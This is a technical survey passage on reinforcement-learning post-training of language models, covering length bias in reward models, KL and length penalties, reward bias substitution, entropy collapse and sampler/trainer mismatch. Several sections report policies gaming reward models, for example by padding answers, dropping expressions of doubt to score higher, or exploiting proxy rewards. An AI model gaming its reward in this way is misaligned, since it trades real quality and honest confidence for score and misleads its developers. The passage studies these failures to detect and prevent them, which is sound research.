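The doubling is surprising because this reward model seems to penalize padding in other tests. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested it and four other reward models on GSM8K questions, using correct answers of about 171 words and wrong ones of about 184. A language model then stretched the correct answers to about 477 words. An unbiased reward model should score the correct answer higher than the wrong one equally often before and after stretching. An older model based on DeBERTa performed at chance on the original answers but usually scored the correct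 ones higher after they were stretched. Several newer models, including the Skywork one, had the opposite bias and scored the wrong answer higher more often when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and apparently overcorrected.

The two results are compatible if the bias depends on the task. Padding adds nothing to a correct calculation, but a longer chat answer can include more suggestions and explanations, which a reward model may overvalue. On RewardBench2, a broader set of prompts, the Skywork model's rewards had a correlation of 0.267 with length, although some of that may reflect real differences in quality. A reward model that passes a length test in mathematics can therefore still inflate the length of chat answers.

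Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias inside the reward model. They found a direction associated with length by subtracting the average activations for concise answers from those for verbose ones, then removed it from the activations before the model computed its score. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between reward and length dropped from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. They tested the correction by picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers, which optimizes against the reward model less strongly than a long training run can.

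### What a KL penalty can restrain

A KL penalty discourages a policy from moving away from the reference model, but writing longer answers may not require moving very far. Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers to a prompt exceed 500 tokens. A policy that writes only those answers, in the same proportions as before, has a KL divergence of $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats for the whole answer. With a coefficient of 0.04, the penalty reduces the reward by 0.09. If the policy instead wrote only a kind of text that the reference model produces once in a million answers, the divergence would be 13.8 nats and the penalty 0.55. The penalty therefore discourages bizarre text more strongly than fluent but long-winded answers.

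Singhal and colleagues' results fit this. On RLCD, models trained with their length-only reward won 64% of comparisons with a KL penalty and 51% without one, and they suggest that the penalty kept out repetitive text. *What Broke & Why* likewise blames a weak penalty, combined with a reward for surface features, when a model produces loops or nonsense while its reward holds steady or rises. But when Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12, answers shrank from 230 to 120 tokens on WebGPT and went from 94 to 97 on RLCD. Most of the reward gain on both datasets still came from length, and larger coefficients interfered with learning.

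Gao and colleagues found that, at any given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with and without a KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect on the score as stopping early. They caution that this may depend on their training settings.

The KL penalty can fail more severely if a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the base model. Such a policy can put a tiny probability on a few vastly overrated answers, which adds little KL divergence. With light-tailed errors, the best policy becomes more useful as the penalty weakens. The reward models they measured appeared to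 be light-tailed.

A deliberate attack can change that. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment that used optimisation to search for token sequences that exploit the reward model. Under a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed. The score usually levelled off under a penalty based on the Rényi divergence, which can be set to penalise large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. A small bonus on every token is enough to cause length hacking, even without extreme errors in the reward.

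### Length penalties and GR3

A more direct remedy is to penalize length, usually by subtracting a term from the reward, for example $R'_i = R_i - \lambda |o_i|$. In the two-part reward above, setting $\lambda$ equal to $c$ would cancel the bonus exactly, but a real reward model's bonus is unknown and varies with the prompt.

A subtracted penalty also applies to wrong answers. If every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only by length, and the shortest answer gets the highest advantage. GRPO's normalization then scales these advantages up to the usual size, however small $\lambda$ is. Li and colleagues report that subtracted penalties lowered the task reward at every strength they tried, because the policy could gain by shortening its answers without getting them right.

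Their alternative, GR3 (Group Relative Reward Rescaling), multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$R'_i = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha \, |o_i| / \bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length in the group and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Shortening an answer with zero reward does not raise its reward, and length matters more for better answers. Using the group's own average allows longer answers to harder prompts.

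The table shows this calculation for a group of four answers averaging 1,000 tokens. The advantages are the rescaled rewards minus their group mean, before GRPO's division.

| Answer | Reward, α = 0.33 | Advantage, α = 0.33 | Reward, α = 1 | Advantage, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | 0.86 | +0.31 | 0.67 | +0.29 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.75 | +0.20 | 0.50 | +0.13 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
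| Wrong, 500 tokens | 0 | −0.55 | 0 | −0.38 |

At a strength of 0.33, training still slightly reinforces the longest correct answer, but at 1 it makes that answer less likely, which is harmful if the problem needed the extra reasoning. Li and colleagues therefore use a short trial at the start of training to find the largest strength $\alpha$ at which an answer with the group's top reward and average length would almost always keep a non-negative advantage. They also discard groups in which every answer has the maximum reward, because length would again be the only difference.

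In the chat experiments, GR3 kept Qwen3-8B's answers at practically their original length. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

| Model and method | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Average tokens | AlpacaEval score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
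| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Greater length cannot explain GR3's gain on Qwen3-8B, so most of the extra text that GRPO produced was evidently unnecessary for the higher score.

The chat runs used an $\alpha$ of only 0.00133, so an answer twice the average length loses 0.13% more of its reward than one of average length. This may be enough because a sigmoid maps the training reward to between 0 and 1. Two answers that score 6 and 7 points above a reference answer on the reward model's scale would receive 0.9975 and 0.9991, a difference about as small as the penalty. If so, the penalty has more influence as the policy improves, which would also explain why answers first grew and then shrank during GR3 training.

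#### How penalties suppress useful reasoning

GR3 also shortened answers when the reward came from a verifier. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 60.1% with 7,923 tokens per answer after GR3 training, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens after GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, the GR3 model used 7,504 tokens instead of 10,956 but scored slightly lower, 41.6% compared with 42.4%. In tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter version, raising $\alpha$ to 1 made answers much shorter but lost much of the improvement from training.

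With rewards of 0 and 1, rescaling is equivalent to subtracting a penalty from correct answers only. How the penalty measures length then makes a large difference. One of the methods that Nohara and colleagues used to vary answer length combines RLOO advantages with the reward

$$R_i = \mathbf{1}[o_i \text{ is correct}] \left( 1 - \alpha \, s\!\left( \frac{|o_i| - m}{\sigma_\ell} \right) \right)$$

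where $s$ is the sigmoid function, and $m$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths for that prompt. The intention is to spare hard problems that need long reasoning. But on easy problems the model often gives answers of almost equal length, so $\sigma_\ell$ is small. If it is 10 tokens, an answer 10 tokens longer than average pays as much extra as one 3,000 tokens longer than average on a problem where $\sigma_\ell$ is 3,000.

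Li and colleagues compared a penalty of this kind with a fixed length threshold and GR3, each after 800 training steps.

| Method | AIME 2024 | Average tokens | MATH500 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Fixed threshold of 4,000 tokens | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Penalty scaled by the spread of lengths, strength 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
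| GR3 | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

The fixed threshold mostly hurt performance on the harder benchmark, and the penalty scaled by the spread of lengths mostly hurt performance on the easier one. In one example, a model trained with the spread-scaled penalty was asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees. It wrote one line of reasoning and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i. GR3 avoided both problems here because a group's average length, unlike the spread, does not shrink towards zero when its answers become similar.

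### When the pressure moves to another flaw

A length penalty can shorten answers and still make the model worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and the same Skywork reward model that Li and colleagues used. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds. As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, dropped from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became worse at separating correct from incorrect answers. Accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU did not change, so checking only length and MMLU would have missed the decline.

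Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They attribute it to the length penalty redirecting the optimisation towards another feature that the reward model overvalues. Fein and colleagues' results make this plausible. All five of their reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an expression of doubt, and adding such an expression before correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Removing an expression of doubt therefore both shortens an answer and raises its score.

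Confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused the damage. The shift towards confidence may not explain all of it, because confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points. A subtracted penalty can also reward brevity even when content is lost, as Li and colleagues found. GR3 might avoid that problem, but its chat evaluation did not include factual accuracy or stated confidence.

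Checking the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot rule out substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction can help with one reference model and cause substitution or reduce true quality with another, even though its results on the fixed set are identical. The trained policy writes different answers from those in the set, and the correction may not hold for them.

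They show a related problem with a published method that estimates how reward depends on length and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models on AlpacaEval prompts, the method cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to all prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the models ended up favouring shorter answers, three of them with a stronger correlation than before the correction. RLOO and GRPO compare only answers to the same prompt, so the pooled correlation is a poor measure of the pressure on length during training.

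The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough to show that the correction had removed a bias without creating or strengthening another. To show this, a developer has to train a model with the corrected reward, or use that reward to select answers, and then measure the answers' true quality and any other features that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user).

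### Answers cut off at the length limit

A verifier usually marks an answer cut off at the length limit as wrong, even if its reasoning was sound, because there is no final result to check. The limit therefore acts as a length penalty. Yang and colleagues set it at 3,072 tokens, which cut off about a tenth of the answers early in training, and the policy gradually learned to stay within it. In a run by He and colleagues, a limit of about 8,000 tokens initially cut off about 40% of answers. Accuracy first rose because more answers finished within the limit, and completed answers became more accurate only after about 100 steps.

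*DAPO* argues that penalizing truncated answers adds noise to the reward, because a good chain of reasoning that needed a few more tokens gets the same reward as endless repetition. Its first remedy, overlong filtering, leaves truncated answers out of the loss. This made training more stable and improved accuracy.

But filtering can itself lengthen answers, because an answer that rambles until the limit is no longer penalized. Whether filtering helps seems to depend on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found a clear benefit at 8,000 tokens, but at 32,000 the model trained without filtering was more concise and more accurate. *Part I* also reports large benefits at 8,000 tokens, but at 20,000 filtering led to longer answers, and the answers it removed were mostly unproductive. Many answers cut off at a short limit are probably still on their way to a solution, whereas more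 of those cut off at a long limit are stuck, and training should discourage them.

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) compared full and partial filtering of truncated answers on programming tasks. Full filtering, which left out every truncated answer, made length grow quickly towards the limit, and performance rose early and then declined. Partial filtering left out a truncated answer only if it met further conditions, such as containing no repetition. Training was then more stable and ended with higher performance than with full filtering or none.

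*DAPO*'s soft overlong punishment starts before the limit, so the model gets a graded warning. With $|o|$ as the answer's length in tokens, it adds the following to the reward:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & |o| \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - |o|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < |o| \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & |o| > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

The penalty is −0.5 at 18,432 tokens, halfway through the range. *DAPO* gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, so a correct answer of that length earns 0.5. Even at 20,480 tokens it earns 0, still more than any wrong answer. Dynamic sampling also discards groups in which every answer is wrong, where a length penalty would only train the model to write shorter wrong answers.

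The soft penalty can still suppress useful reasoning. Suppose a group of 16 has 14 short correct answers, one short wrong answer and one correct answer of 18,432 tokens. The mean reward is 0.84, and the long correct answer's reward is 0.34 below that, so the answer becomes less likely. This does little harm if the short solutions are just as reliable, but it could discourage a slower method that the model needs for harder problems.

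A length limit can also prevent the reward from penalizing excess length. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries for a video platform and earns reward when the rewritten query finds relevant videos. The system truncated each rewrite at a maximum length before scoring it, so any text past the limit did not affect the reward. Within the limit, the model learned to add clauses covering several things the user might have meant, because the relevance model gave slightly higher scores for broader keyword coverage. The developers addressed the two problems separately, multiplying the reward by one factor that falls once a rewrite exceeds a target length and another that applies whenever the system truncates it.

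## Sudden collapse: rising entropy, unstable ratios and mismatched samplers

The failures described so far mostly develop over hundreds of steps. A run can also break down within a few dozen, usually with a jump in entropy or in the size of the gradient, after which the model writes gibberish or repeats itself. The main suspected causes are penalties on wrong answers, unreliable importance ratios, and software that samples answers with different probabilities from those the training code computes. Plain RLOO makes one update per batch and uses no importance ratios, so only the first and third of these can affect it.

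### Whether penalties on wrong answers raise entropy

In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that repeated failure raises entropy. On a hard task, most answers in a group are wrong, and the model may be confident in its mistakes. Training lowers the probability of the mistaken tokens, which raises the probability of others. If correct answers are too rare to absorb that probability, they argue, it spreads across the vocabulary and the distribution flattens. They call this "entropy collapse", although the term usually refers to falling entropy.

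*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts that entropy will fall. When training penalises a token, the logits of the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternative gains most. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves the same ordering of gains.

The three-token case from the section on falling entropy shows when each prediction holds. The table gives the changes after one update with an advantage of −1.

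| Penalised token | Change in the 70% token | Change in the 20% token | Change in the 10% token | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 70% token | −0.098η | +0.072η | +0.026η | +0.141η |
| The 10% token | +0.182η | −0.048η | −0.134η | −0.321η |

The entropy changes are the same as in that section, so Shi and colleagues' prediction holds for confident mistakes, and the opposite holds for unlikely tokens. When training penalises the 10% token, the 20% token also loses probability, although the update did not target it. *e3* (2025) proves a version of the result for confident mistakes. If the most likely action is wrong, an update that includes penalties raises entropy at least as often as the policy samples that action.

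But a majority of wrong answers is not enough by itself to make failures dominate the update. Advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so the total push from successes equals the total push from failures at any success rate. Shi and colleagues calculate that the advantages of successful answers need multiplying by 1.2 to 3 to keep failures from dominating, but they assume that the average negative advantage is one to two times as large as the average positive one. Because the two totals are always equal, the required factor is 1.

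The argument doesn't explain gibberish either. When training penalises the 70% token, the 20% token's probability grows by 36% of its own value per unit of η, while that of a nearly impossible token grows by 16%. Implausible tokens therefore become less likely relative to plausible alternatives, and can come to dominate only if something else goes wrong.

The experiments in *R3L* are compatible with the argument but do not test it directly. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, GRPO's reward levelled off at about 0.4. The gradient norm passed 400 around step 190, and the KL divergence from the reference model exceeded 10 after step 200. The paper doesn't plot entropy for this run. When the sampler received new weights only every 10 steps, GRPO peaked at 0.389 before collapsing, while a version with the positive advantages tripled reached 0.778. With updates every 20 steps, which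 should be harder, plain GRPO scored 0.742 and did not collapse, so chance probably played a large part in which runs failed.

### When correct answers lose probability

All answers share the same network, so a penalty on one can lower the probability of another. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this in models that learn to answer questions with a search engine. Between about steps 60 and 120, correct answers became less likely while the reward was still rising. Their probability then dropped sharply, the gradient exploded and the run collapsed. Entropy surged, and the model began to produce random tokens, but answer length hardly changed.

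The curves of falling probability and rising entropy are less independent than they look, because the average negative log-probability of sampled answers is itself an estimate of entropy. A separate experiment by Deng and colleagues is more convincing. They sampled eight answers to each of 50 questions, kept the questions that had both correct and incorrect answers, made one GRPO update per question and measured the probability of the same correct answers again. When they started from the policies of steps 120 to 140, the update made correct answers less likely for more than half of the questions.

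By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong answers retrieved the same documents as the first search in a correct one. GRPO penalises that useful search along with the rest of the wrong answer. Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applies only when an answer loses probability, and only to the tokens responsible. It raised average performance over GRPO by 45% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These are relative gains over runs that tend to collapse, so they partly measure the benefit of avoiding collapse.

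Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, found that entropy can also rise and subside repeatedly. They trained agents on ALFWorld and on a simulated shopping site. Once the agents had learned the required format, correct and wrong attempts had similar internal representations, so penalizing wrong attempts also made correct ones less likely. Entropy rose and the attempts became more varied, which weakened this interference. Training could then reinforce correct attempts until the attempts became similar again. Repeated sentences and invented product details were more common while entropy was high. A loss that separates the representations of correct and wrong attempts raised one Llama model's success rate from 0% to 79.69%, but added only 2.81% to the ALFWorld accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B.

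Li, Im and Li consider this cycle specific to agents, but breakdowns also occur without tools. *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports both entropy collapse and sharp instability in GRPO runs with identical settings on geometry problems with diagrams. The developers of *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a large reasoning model, found that the ends of long answers became garbled as they raised the length limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens.

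The developers traced this to wrong answers getting longer faster than correct ones. Advantages sum to zero over a group, but at positions that only wrong answers reach, every advantage is negative. They changed how they averaged the loss, tightened two limits on the size of updates, and stopped any answer after 3,000 consecutive tokens that each had a probability above 0.99. The last rule catches repetitive loops, which have entropy close to zero and can therefore lower a batch's average entropy, whereas garbled text can raise it.

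### Importance ratios over a long answer

When a developer reuses a batch, the exact correction for the change in policy weights each answer by its new probability divided by its old one. This is the product of the answer's token ratios. If every token in a 1,000-token answer is 1% more likely than before, the product is

$$1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000$$

If every token is 1% less likely, the product is about 0.00004. These are extreme cases, because all the differences are in the same direction. If the differences were random and independent, at about 1% each, the product would typically lie between 0.73 and 1.37. But an update reinforces or penalises all the tokens of an answer together, so differences caused by training are far from independent.

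GRPO avoids the product of ratios by weighting each token with its own ratio. This corrects for the change in that token's probability but not for the change in the probability of the text before it. GRPO's clipping also sets no upper limit on the ratio for tokens in wrong answers. If such a token had a probability of 0.001 when sampled and other updates have since raised it to 0.02, its weight in the update is its ratio, 20.

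| Method | Ratio | Effect of passing the bound in the direction of the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | One per token | The token's gradient disappears |
| GSPO | One per answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios | The whole answer's gradient disappears |
| CISPO | One per token | The weight stops growing, but the token keeps its gradient |

#### GSPO

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that GRPO's ratios cannot correct anything because each rests on a single sampled token. That goes too far: a weighted estimate from one sample is correct on average, and a batch contains many of them. Their other complaint is sounder, that the ratios add noise that accumulates over long answers. GSPO replaces them with

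$$s_i = \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)} \right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

In the example with 1% differences, $s_i$ is 1.01 instead of 21,000. Because this average varies so little, Zheng and colleagues set the clipping bounds at 0.9997 and 1.0004, compared with 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO. At the upper bound, a 1,000-token answer is 1.5 times as likely as before, and a 10,000-token answer is 55 times as likely.

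When a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base was trained with four updates per batch, GSPO was stable and reached higher accuracy than GRPO for the same compute, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. GSPO's weights probably contribute little to these results, since most of those that survive clipping are almost exactly 1. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the weights in training on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the learning curves with and without them mostly overlapped. GSPO therefore seems to work mainly by discarding answers whose probability has changed too much.

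GSPO isn't always the better choice. In Shi and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it scored below GRPO on eight of nine benchmarks. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) warns that GSPO's tight bounds can slow learning. Liu, Yin and colleagues found that GSPO can also shorten a model's answers, a problem that LUSPO corrects.

#### CISPO

The *MiniMax-M1* developers had a different complaint about GRPO. With 16 updates per batch, clipping removed rare words such as "However" and "Wait", which often begin a change of direction in the reasoning, after the first update. CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization) keeps them by maximising

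$$\frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \text{sg}\big( \min(\rho_{i,t}, \, 1 + \varepsilon_{\text{high}}) \big) \, A_i \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})$$

The symbol sg means that training treats the weight as a constant. Suppose "Wait" appears in a correct answer and its probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.02, so its ratio is 2. With a bound of 1.2, GRPO stops reinforcing it, while CISPO keeps reinforcing it with a weight of 1.2. The cap also limits the weight of 20 in the earlier example.

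On Qwen2.5-32B, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many steps. However, its formula doesn't stop a token's probability from rising further, and Lambert notes that capping the weights reduces noise but introduces bias. The garbled text in *MiniMax-M1* appeared during CISPO training, and lowering $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ was part of the fix.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

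Developers usually generate answers with one program, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP or Megatron. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This makes nominally on-policy training off-policy from the first update.

Most of these differences are tiny. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a small average gap but a maximum of up to 1.0, which means that one program gave a token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0. *LongCat-Next* (2026), which describes a multimodal model, reports that a single token with a large gap could set off a collapse. The sampler gave that token a probability above 0.4 and the trainer as little as 0.01,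 while the probabilities of the other tokens in the answer differed by about 0.001.

Plain RLOO has no clipping or weighting to limit the damage. Write $q_v$ for the sampler's probability of token $v$ and $p_v$ for the trainer's. If $\bar{A}$ is the average advantage at a position under the sampler, the expected update there is

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim q}\left[ A_v \nabla_\theta \log p_v \right] = \bar{A} \; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim q}\left[ \nabla_\theta \log p_v \right] + \operatorname{Cov}_{v \sim q}\left( A_v, \nabla_\theta \log p_v \right)$$

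The first term on the right is zero when $q$ equals $p$, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the gradient unbiased. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call this term the drift, following Marek and Ryabinin, and show that it equals $-\bar{A} \, \nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$. It moves the trainer towards the sampler when the average advantage $\bar{A}$ is positive and away from it when $\bar{A}$ is negative.

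For example, suppose the sampler gives one of two tokens a probability of 80% and the trainer gives it 90%. If both tokens have an advantage of −1, neither is better, so training should leave the probabilities unchanged. But the expected update pushes the trainer's probability above 90%, with a gradient of 0.1 on the difference between the two logits.

This adds an imbalance that was missing from Shi and colleagues' argument. Advantages sum to zero over a group, but the average advantage after a mistake is negative because most continuations from that point fail. The shared part of those penalties cancels on average when sampling is exact, but with a mismatched sampler it pushes the policy away from the sampler's distribution.

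#### Weighting, masking and centring

Multiplying each token's gradient by $p_v / q_v$ removes the drift exactly, but a few extreme ratios can make the gradient very noisy. Truncated importance sampling (TIS; Yao and colleagues, 2025) therefore caps the ratio at a constant. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) uses the CISPO update for this purpose. IcePop discards tokens whose ratio falls outside an interval. Other methods cap or filter the product of the ratios over a whole answer, where small differences compound again. Score centring subtracts the sampler's average gradient at each position, which removes the first term without changing the ratios.

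Li, Zhou and Lan compared several corrections in a setting close to plain RLOO, with rewards centred within each group but not divided by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. One sampler used 8-bit numbers, and another kept its initial weights throughout. The table gives test accuracy, which was 8.2% before training.

| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Outdated sampler | Both |
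|---|---|---|---|
| Matched sampler, for comparison | 46.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| TIS, cap of 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| TIS with centring | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |

With only 64 test problems, the gaps among the corrected 8-bit runs are too small to rank the methods, but omitting the correction was clearly harmful. The experiment provides less evidence about ordinary rounding differences, because the "matched" run also sampled with vLLM, in the usual 16-bit format, and trained well.

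The outdated sampler was harder to correct because each biased update moves the trainer further from the sampler's old model weights, which biases the next update more. Rounding differences, by contrast, stay about the same size. On Qwen3-1.7B, TIS worked until step 11. By then the importance weights had become so unequal that the batch was equivalent to less than half as many equally weighted samples. Li, Zhou and Lan recommend updating the sampler's model weights at that point, and doing so prevented collapses that clipping alone had not.

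#### Precision and expert routing

Reducing the mismatch at its source avoids the choice between bias and noise. In *MiniMax-M1*, the reward did not grow until the developers switched the model's output layer to 32-bit numbers, which raised the correlation between the two programs' token probabilities from about 0.9 to about 0.99. The developers had not seen the problem in smaller dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Another remedy is to replace BF16 with FP16, which is also a 16-bit format. FP16 has rounding errors an eighth as large but covers a much narrower range of numbers. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* also used a more precise format for its best RLOO checkpoint.

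Mixture-of-experts models are more vulnerable because a router picks a few groups of parameters, called experts, for each token. A rounding difference can change which experts it picks, which affects every later layer. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the disagreement in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. The disagreement stayed close to zero in a dense model but had a long tail of large values in a mixture-of-experts model. The tail was heavier where the programs had picked different experts at more layers.

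They also show that a fixed cap on the ratio treats tokens unevenly. If $\epsilon$ is the disagreement in log-odds, the ratio is

$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1 - p) \, e^{\epsilon}$$

A disagreement of 1 gives a ratio of 2.5 for a token with $p = 0.1$ but only 1.02 for one with $p = 0.99$, so a cap of 2 affects only the unlikely token. The paper's method, calibrated importance sampling, uses the cap $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, which is tighter for likely tokens. It had the highest average accuracy of the methods compared on three mixture-of-experts models. Without a minimum value for $1-p$, though, the cap acted on rounding errors and average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0%.

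Routing also changes as the model learns. Zheng and colleagues found that one update changed about 10% of the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base used for the same answer. GRPO converged properly only when they recorded the old policy's expert choices and reused them during training, which uses extra memory and communication. A related method copies the sampler's expert choices into the trainer. GSPO trained stably without either method.

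Zheng and colleagues suggest that GSPO could even use the sampler's probabilities directly, because averaging over the answer reduces the effect of small errors. The error on the token in *LongCat-Next* is too large for this. Its probability falls from 0.4 to 0.01, which changes the ratio of a 1,000-token answer to 0.9963, well below their lower bound of 0.9997. GSPO would then discard the answer if it was wrong but still train on it if it was correct.

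*LongCat-Next* filters out tokens by the absolute difference between the two probabilities, after other approaches had only delayed the rise in entropy by a few steps. Its plots alone cannot establish what caused the collapse, because a collapse can also worsen the mismatch. Higher entropy means less likely tokens, and Yu, Zhao and colleagues' formula implies that the same disagreement then produces larger ratios. The filter's success is better evidence that the mismatched tokens caused the collapse. According to Shi and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a narrower filter, which removes answers with negative advantages if the policy has diverged too far on them.

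## What to monitor and how to read it

Training software can log enough to reveal most of these failures, but most of the curves have more than one possible explanation. Entropy falls in healthy runs as well as in collapsing ones, and answers can grow longer whether or not the extra reasoning helps. A developer therefore has to read several signals together, track some of them separately for correct and incorrect answers, and confirm a suspected cause with a small experiment.

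The loss curve is the least useful metric to monitor. At the first update on a batch, every importance ratio is 1, so without a KL penalty GRPO's objective equals the average advantage, which is zero however good the answers are. With DAPO's token averaging, the objective at that point depends on whether the correct answers are longer than the wrong ones. For similar reasons, *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026) advises ignoring the trend of the loss and watching only for sudden jumps.

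### Reward, held-out accuracy and pass@k

Accuracy on problems outside the training set is the main measure of success, and training reward is a poor substitute for it. *DAPO* reports that reward rose steadily in most experiments but that final training reward often had little correlation with validation accuracy, which it interprets as overfitting to the training problems. The correlation may also be weak simply because reward ends at a similar level in every run, leaving little variation for accuracy to correlate with. In either case, training reward cannot show which run produced the better model. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026; cited earlier as *What Broke & Why*) mentions a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

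The comparison is especially useful when the reward is a proxy for correctness. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) covers training without answer keys, where an answer can earn reward by matching the most common answer to the same prompt. It computes this proxy reward and the true reward on the same samples. If the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, the policy is exploiting the proxy.

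Accuracy curves on small test sets can jump even when the model's ability hasn't changed. At 50% accuracy, the standard error from the choice of problems is about 8 points with 36 problems and 2 points with 500. Verma reports that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the evaluation was expanded to 500.

Pass@k shows whether the model can still find a solution in several attempts. Sampling exactly $k$ answers per problem gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually sample a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones and average the following over all problems:

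$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The pass@k estimate is the share of all possible sets of $k$ sampled answers that contain at least one correct answer. With 2 correct answers out of 20, pass@10 is 76%. Inserting the observed success rate of 10% into $1-(1-p)^{10}$ would give 65%, and this method gives estimates that are too low on average. Pass@k can mislead when guessing is easy. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guesses reach a pass@10 of 94%.

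### Entropy and its quantiles

Training batches vary in difficulty, so entropy comparisons over time are more reliable on a fixed set of prompts at a fixed sampling temperature. *DAPO* advises keeping entropy within a suitable range. Very low entropy means the model has stopped exploring, and very high entropy often comes with gibberish and repetition. *DAPO* also found that a slow rise in entropy helped performance, though the mathematics runs with REPO-R and ADAPO showed no such benefit.

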